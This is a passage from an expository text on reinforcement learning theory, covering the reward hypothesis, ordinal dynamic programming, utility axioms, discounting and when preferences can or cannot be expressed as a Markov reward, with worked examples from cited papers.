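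In *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024) rated whole episodes with the Elo system that ranks chess players. When one episode beats another, its rating rises by an amount that depends on how surprising the win was, and the program uses the rating as its reward. They cite the economic theory that people can rank goods but can't measure their utility. But an Elo rating is a cardinal number based on an assumed curve relating rating differences to the chance of winning, and the program spreads it over the episode's steps and sums the resulting rewards. Ju and colleagues report better results than several other methods on four Atari games. The preferences again came from numbers. In Pong, for instance, the episode with the better point difference won, and the longer episode won if two lost games had the same difference.

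Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, trained a reward function from episodes that people or simulated raters had marked as bad, neutral or good. Their method uses the order of these marks without assigning them numbers. On simulated robots, it matched or outperformed earlier methods based on ratings and comparisons. The learned reward function is numeric, and an ordinary learning program then maximizes it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, also describes turning ordered judgments into numeric rewards. Developers either split rankings of several answers into pairs or fit them with a statistical model that gives every answer a score.

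Tree search has become less central in work on language models, for reasons mostly unrelated to the scale of the rewards. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that training with tree search may give only modest gains over simpler methods that sample a group of answers and reinforce the better ones. It attributes this to the visit counts in the exploration bonus. The search counts branches separately even when they express the same idea in different words, so it keeps exploring ideas it has already tried. The paper proposes a learned count that related branches share. Ordinal MCTS uses the same visit counts, and paraphrases would probably also distort its Borda scores, since each one would add another copy of the same idea to the benchmark used to compute them.

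## When an ordering of behaviour amounts to a numeric reward

Several of the learning programs just described turned rankings into a numeric reward. If every sensible ranking of behaviour can be converted this way, ordinal methods may be unnecessary. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated the strongest form of this view in 2004. His reward hypothesis is that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a numeric reward.

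The hypothesis combines three claims. The weakest is that numbers can represent a ranking of histories. Finitely many histories can always be numbered from worst to best, and any other increasing numbers would work equally well. Numbering fails only for some rankings of a continuous range of options, such as lexicographic ones. A stronger claim is that the numbers also reflect attitudes to risk, so that their averages rank lotteries over histories correctly. This holds only for preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The strongest claim is that a history's number is the sum of the rewards at each step, which requires further conditions.

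### Backward induction without numbers

A planner can work backwards from the last step without numbers. Mitten in 1974 and Sobel in 1975 studied this under the name ordinal dynamic programming. Mitten assumed that the planner can rank partial plans in each state, and looked for conditions on these rankings that guarantee an optimal policy.

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, start instead from a single ranking of probability distributions over whole histories. The process has a fixed number of steps, and what happens next may depend on the entire history so far. The ranking must be complete, transitive and consistent, where consistency means that if B is at least as good as A, then B mixed with any C is at least as good as A mixed with C in the same proportion. Under these conditions, some deterministic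 policy is best from the start and after every history that can occur.

The proof uses backward induction. Suppose the planner knows the best way to continue from every history that is one step longer than the current one. Any other policy produces a mixture of continuations, because its actions and the environment may both be random. By consistency, replacing each continuation with the best one can't make the mixture worse. The result is a mixture over actions, which is no better than the best single action in it. The planner therefore only needs to compare actions, without adding or averaging values.

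Possibility grades have the corresponding property, and quantiles lack it. Colaço Carr and colleagues also give an example with no optimal policy. A program acts twice, each time either pressing a button or not, and after its first action it sees a green or a red light with equal probability. Each press makes a run better if the run is certain to begin with no press and a green light, and worse otherwise. At the start the red light is still possible, so the best plan is never to press. Once the program has not pressed and has seen green, the best action is to press. No policy is best at both points, so none is optimal in their sense, although a resolute planner could follow the plan that looked best at the start.

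Processes without a fixed end need one more condition, that the distant future matters less and less. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that an optimal stationary policy then exists, using a proof modelled on Sobel's work. The proof starts with a plan that is optimal from every state. Following the plan's first rule for one step and then restarting the plan is at least as good as the plan itself, because the restarted plan is optimal from whatever state the first step reaches. The planner can repeat this any number of times, and because the distant future matters less and less, following the first rule forever is also optimal.

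### A planner who breaks ties

Some rankings meet the conditions of Colaço Carr and colleagues even though no numeric reward can represent them. Their example is a planner who ranks policies by one average and uses a second only to break ties. In the two-state example, she could minimize the expected number of bottom rewards and then, to break ties, maximize the expected number of top rewards, both over a fixed number of steps without discounting.

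With one step left, neither action in state 1 earns a bottom reward, so the tie-break applies and the risky action is optimal for her. With two or more steps left, the safe action is optimal because the risky one may lead to state 2 and a bottom reward, which the safe action avoids.

No numbers represent this ranking, because no lottery between the top and bottom rewards is exactly as good as the middle reward. A lottery is worse than the middle reward if it has any chance of the bottom reward, and better if it has none. In this process, however, a numeric planner reaches the same policy if the top reward is worth 1, the bottom reward 0, and the middle reward anything between 2/3 and 1.

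The value of the middle reward has to change with the environment. If the risky action led to state 2 only 1 percent of the time, the middle reward would have to exceed about 0.99. For any fixed value below 1, some environment has a risk so small that the numeric planner accepts it and the tie-breaking planner does not. This matters to a designer who has to write the reward before knowing where the program will run.

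### Who rejects the axioms

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions to lotteries over finite histories. Each condition rules out some people's preferences, but if a preference meets all four, each history gets a utility, as each destination did in the holiday example.

Completeness rules out being unable to compare two goals, which is different from being indifferent between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang has discussed whether values such as justice and mercy can be compared, and the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects to the reward hypothesis because expressing a goal as a single reward makes all of its parts comparable.

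Transitivity excludes the cycles of the winning probability. For Bowling and colleagues, a goal with cyclical preferences isn't coherent.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends independence by treating each mixture as a coin toss between the option a person chose and a third option that both mixtures share. Suppose someone has already tossed the coin but she hasn't seen the result. If it landed on the third option, her choice makes no difference. Otherwise she gets the option she chose, so she should choose the one she prefers.

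In Allais's experiment, both options in the first pair include a 66 percent chance of $2,400, and the second pair replaces it with a 66 percent chance of nothing. The coin argument implies that this change can't affect which option people prefer, but for the people in the experiment it does. A defender of independence must call this a mistake, while a critic can answer that certainty has a value of its own, and that the shared chance of $2,400 is what made one of the first two options certain.

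Goals with constraints also violate independence. Suppose a taxi company wants to earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average.

| Option | Earnings | Energy | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 8 | yes |
| B | 9 | 12 | no |
| Half A, half C | 4.5 | 7 | yes |
| Half B, half C | 6.5 | 9 | yes |

C is a short trip that earns 4 and uses 6 units. The company prefers A to B, but mixing each with C reverses the preference, because the short trips bring B's average under the limit. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to argue that such a goal is not a rational preference by their definition. Many companies and regulators state their goals as limits on averages, so the axiom excludes a common kind of requirement.

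The tie-breaking planner violates continuity because it has no break-even lottery, and the doctor for whom no number of cures makes up for one death violates it too. The mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped this condition in 1953 and obtained utilities that are lists of numbers, compared lexicographically. Someone who keeps only the other three conditions can therefore still use numbers, but needs more than one per outcome.

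### From utilities of histories to rewards for steps

Once every history has a utility, it is easy to write that utility as a sum of rewards, one per step. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the amount by which it changes the utility of the history so far. The doctor who thinks three bad days in a row are worse than three scattered ones can then give the third day a lower reward. But this reward depends on the whole past. With three reward levels and 20 steps there are about 3.5 billion sequences, and each may need its own number. The harder question is when a reward can depend only on the latest step, which researchers call a Markov reward.

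Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add a condition called memorylessness. The preference between two futures that start from the same state can't depend on how the process reached that state. For example, it rules out a traveller at a station who prefers to go on to a city by train after arriving by taxi, but by coach after arriving by bus.

From this they derive a formula for the utility u of a history that begins with the step t and continues with h:

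u(t, then h) = r(t) + m(t) u(h)

Here r(t) is a reward and m(t) is a positive multiplier on everything that follows. We can score each lottery over the futures that can follow t by its own utility or by its utility with t placed in front. By memorylessness, both scores rank the lotteries in the same order. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities are unique up to positive scaling and shifting, so the second score equals the first multiplied by m(t) plus r(t).

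The multiplier can differ from step to step, so a traveller can prefer each leg of one journey to the matching leg of another, yet prefer the other journey overall. Suppose the taxi is worth 2 with a multiplier of 0.1, the bus is worth 1 with a multiplier of 1, the train is worth 3 and the coach is worth 2.5. The traveller prefers the taxi to the bus and the train to the coach. But the taxi followed by the train is worth 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.3, and the bus followed by the coach is worth 1 + 1 × 2.5 = 3.5.

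To exclude such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen the condition to additivity, which says that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when the past is changed in the same way in one branch of both. An even chance of "h or nothing" is the same lottery as an even chance of "nothing or h". Putting t in front of the first item in each gives an even chance of "t then h, or nothing" and an even chance of "t alone, or h", and additivity implies that the planner is indifferent between them. Equating their expected utilities gives r(t) + m(t) u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 and utility is a plain sum of rewards. Adding a constant chance that the process ends after each step reproduces ordinary discounting.

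For some goals, such as winning at chess or freestyle swimming, only the final state matters, whereas in gymnastics and diving the way it is reached counts too. When only the final state matters, a history's utility is a number for its last state minus a number for its first.

Bowling and colleagues replace both conditions with a single axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It relies on a way to compare the sizes of preferences using lotteries alone. Someone prefers A to B exactly as strongly as C to D if she is indifferent between an even lottery over A and D and an even lottery over B and C. With uneven odds, she can also express that one preference is half or a third as strong as another. The axiom requires that placing a step t in front of both A and B shrinks the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. For γ(t) = 0.5, she must be indifferent between

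- a 2/3 chance of t followed by A, and a 1/3 chance of B
- a 2/3 chance of t followed by B, and a 1/3 chance of A

Preferences satisfy the four classical conditions and this axiom exactly when the expected discounted sum of some Markov reward represents them, with a discount factor γ(t) for each step. A constant factor below 1 gives the usual discounted MDP, and a constant factor of 1 gives total or average reward. For policies that run forever, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its histories are at least as good from some length onwards.

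The axiom is close to the conclusion it is used to prove, since it already includes the discount factors. It is still useful to a designer, who can test it by considering two lotteries. Bowling and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that builds the reward and the discount factors from preferences that satisfy all five conditions.

### Discount factors that vary

Pitis had reached the formula with a reward and a multiplier in 2019 by ranking prospects, which are pairs of a starting state and a policy, instead of completed histories. In a completed history the outcome of every risk is already settled, so it is unclear whether a risk that turned out well should count against it. Pitis adds three conditions to the four classical ones: policies that produce the same process are equally good, plans for the next step rank the same just before and just after the current action, and what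 happens beyond a distant horizon hardly matters.

Pitis argues against a single discount factor with the example of a walker who follows a cliff forever along one of three parallel paths. He assigns a utility of 100 to the low path, 0 to the middle one and 50 to the high one, and also gives utilities to four routes on which the walker jumps down at some point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards that fit the high path and the four jumping routes imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. Pitis proves that no other fixed discount factor works either, although the utilities satisfy all seven of his conditions.

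Pitis's multiplier can exceed 1, so that a step makes the future count for more. Earlier economists had ruled this out because placing such a step in front of the same future over and over, without end, would make differences in utility grow without limit. Pitis answers that this endless repetition may be impossible, and that nobody needs to value impossible histories, just as a chess program needn't evaluate a game in which one player makes the same pawn move forever. Bowling and colleagues keep their discount factors at or below 1, and their preferences cover histories whether or not an environment can produce them.

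A fixed discount factor is less of a problem if only the best policy matters. Pitis shows that for any factor γ below 1, some reward function makes the truly optimal policy optimal and gives it the right value. This reward is the action's true utility when the best policy is followed afterwards, minus γ times the expected utility of the next state under that policy. But the designer must know the best policy's utility to write this reward, and the reward may still rank inferior policies wrongly. A learning program that never finds the optimum could therefore settle on the worse of two inferior policies.

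*AdaGamma* (2026) adapts the discount factor to the state during learning, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) combines general forms of discounting with risk-sensitive learning. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) extends the axiomatic approach to entropy-regularized policies, which give up some reward to act more randomly.

### What a ranking of histories already fixes

Ranking whole histories by their discounted sums can also fix the spacing of the rewards, without any lotteries. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all infinite histories in the same order, then their discounted totals differ only by a positive scaling and a shift.

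In the two-state example, let the top reward be 1, the bottom reward 0 and the middle reward u, with β = 0.5. Earning the middle reward forever is worth 2u. One top reward followed by bottom rewards forever is worth 1, so a planner who prefers the middle rewards has u above 0.5. Two top rewards before the bottom ones are worth 1.5, so preferring the middle rewards then means u is above 0.75. With three top rewards, worth 1.75, it means u is above 0.875. The designer who chose rewards of 2, 1 and 0 is indifferent in the first comparison, while the one who chose 10, 9 and 0 prefers the middle rewards in all three. Sequences of top and bottom rewards can reach every total between 0 and 2, so one of them is as good as the middle reward forever, and finding it determines u.

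Skalse and Abate leave open whether the limit of 0.5 is necessary, but some limit is. With a discount factor of 0.1, the first step where two histories differ outweighs everything after it, so a middle reward of 0.5 produces the same ranking as one of 0.6.

The theorem allows little variation in attitudes to risk. Suppose a person is indifferent between the middle reward forever and one top reward followed by bottom rewards, which makes u equal to 0.5 when β = 0.5. She would also give up the middle reward forever for a lottery between top rewards forever and bottom rewards forever only if the chance of the top rewards were at least 90 percent, which makes u equal to 0.9. Both preferences are reasonable, but no discounted sum with β = 0.5 reproduces them together. Economists would call her risk-averse and apply a curved utility function to the totals. Skalse and Abate's theorem implies that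 none of the standard curves (exponential, isoelastic and quadratic) can be built into a Markov reward with a fixed discount factor of at least 0.5.

Their result covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. If the process is a tree in which each history ends in its own final state, a designer can put the curve into the reward for that state, but she has to know the whole tree. Variable multipliers also allow one exception. If G is a plain, undiscounted total and its utility is 1 − e^(−αG), then a step with reward r turns a future utility v into

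(1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) v

Exponential risk aversion over a plain sum of rewards fits Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's formula, with a multiplier of e^(−αr), so it is memoryless but not additive.

Other risk-averse goals are even harder to express as a numeric reward. Bowling and colleagues consider a program that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Its goal is to maximize the average total minus, say, three times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, which scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of whatever came first gives a total of exactly 1, which scores 1. This better policy has to remember the first reward, so Bowling and colleagues add the reward to the state, after which a Markov reward can produce the right behaviour.

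The ranking still can't be reproduced by a numeric reward, because a variance penalty violates independence. A guaranteed total of 2 scores higher than a guaranteed total of 1. Mixing each equally with a guaranteed 1 reverses the order, because the second still scores 1 and the first drops to 0.75.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask whether a Markov reward can express every task in a given environment. They define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies or a partial ranking of histories. For each type, they find tasks that no Markov reward can express.

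One of their example tasks is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever it is. For instance, a car on a road with two stretches can drive on the left or the right of each. Driving on the same side throughout is acceptable, and switching is not. The designer assigns rewards l₁ and r₁ to the left and right sides of the first stretch, and l₂ and r₂ to those of the second.

| Policy | Value | Acceptable |
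|---|---|---|
| Left, left | l₁ + l₂ | yes |
| Right, right | r₁ + r₂ | yes |
| Left, right | l₁ + r₂ | no |
| Right, left | r₁ + l₂ | no |

The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be worth more than both of the others. If each acceptable policy is worth 2, at least one way of switching sides is worth 2 or more. Discounting the second stretch doesn't change this, because it multiplies l₂ and r₂ by the same factor.

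Bowling and colleagues reply that this task violates their fifth axiom, because which side is better on the second stretch depends on which side the car used on the first. The remedy is again to add memory, so that the state records the side the car has used and the designer can reward staying on it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that two richer languages can express an ordering of this type directly: reward machines, which are reward rules with a small memory of their own, and temporal logic, which describes what must happen during a run.

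The reply is sound, but it changes the question. The reward defined by changes in utility showed that any utility over histories can be expressed as a Markov reward if the state includes enough memory. Whether a Markov reward exists therefore depends on the designer's choice of states as well as on her preferences.

In another example, the only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that neither reaches. Both produce the same histories, so no reward can separate them. Pitis, and Bowling and colleagues, exclude such preferences by assumption, which seems reasonable for a designer who cares about what happens. If she also cares about how a program would behave in an emergency, she should let the emergency occur with some probability in the model.

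To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues also drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not the tasks people usually have in mind, so these shares don't show how often a real designer would run into the problem.

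A linear program finds a suitable reward for any single environment in polynomial time, or proves that none exists. The program only has to separate the acceptable policies from those that differ from one of them in a single action. Abel and colleagues tested this in a small grid with a flag to reach and a fire to avoid, where moves sometimes slip sideways. The acceptable policies kept well clear of the fire. With the constructed reward, Q-learning quickly found an acceptable policy, whereas the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour.

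A reward built this way may not work in other environments. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate reach a similar result for instructions about what must remain possible, such as never entering a state from which the program cannot return to its starting point. A designer who knows the environment can list the states to penalize, but no ordinary reward captures the instruction in every environment.

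### Several goals at once

Designers often have several rewards in mind, for example one for safety and one for speed. Skalse and Abate ask when a single Markov reward can produce a ranking of policies based on their values under several rewards. This is possible only if the single reward is a weighted sum of the others. Apart from degenerate cases, no single Markov reward can rank policies by taking the rewards in order of importance, by the lowest of their values, by how many values reach a target, or by one value subject to a minimum for another.

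Suppose one action earns one unit of the first reward, another earns one unit of the second, and the planner wants to maximize the smaller of the two average rewards. Always taking the same action scores 0, while alternating evenly between the two scores 0.5. Any single reward gives the even mixture the average of the two pure policies' values, as on the straight line in the two-state example, so it can't rank the mixture above both.

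Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that several reward signals together can characterize every set of deterministic policies except degenerate ones, which a single signal can't do. Bowling and colleagues point out that such goals break at least one of their axioms, though someone who thinks that safety should have absolute priority will not see this as a drawback.

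### A consequence of coherence or a modelling choice

The theorems support treating numeric reward as a consequence of coherent preference. The conditions are stated without reference to reward, so a designer who has never thought of one may still have preferences that amount to maximizing it. When a goal has no Markov reward, the cause is usually a violated axiom, and adding memory often removes it. Bowling and colleagues respond to the psychological evidence that people violate the classical axioms by distinguishing people's behaviour from their goals. A person who changes her mind when the same choice is described differently may agree, on reflection, that she made a mistake.

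Independence and continuity are harder to defend in this way. Many people who make Allais's choices stand by them after reflection, and a hospital that refuses to trade deaths for cures stands by its refusal too. Their preferences can still be complete, transitive and stable. The results of Colaço Carr and colleagues matter most for the tie-breaking hospital. It can find an optimal policy by working backwards, so it doesn't need a numeric reward to plan coherently. The results are less helpful to people who make Allais's choices, because those choices also conflict with consistency.

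Treating numeric reward as a modelling choice also fits how designers work. The theorems start from a complete ranking of lotteries over histories, which contains far more information than a ranking of reward levels, and no designer has such a ranking written down. Pitis concedes that preferences over his prospects are difficult to express in practice, and that a program only chooses between prospects that begin in the same state. A designer who writes a reward function has usually assumed that numeric rewards can represent the intended preferences, which the axioms are supposed to justify.

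A designer who has one desired policy in mind can avoid the axioms. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a reward of +1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for every other action makes that policy optimal. In that sense the reward hypothesis is trivially true for a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, but the designer must already know what the program should do. Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because programs in complex environments rarely find the best policy. They list as an open problem how much a designer can lose by approximating an inexpressible goal with an ordinary reward.
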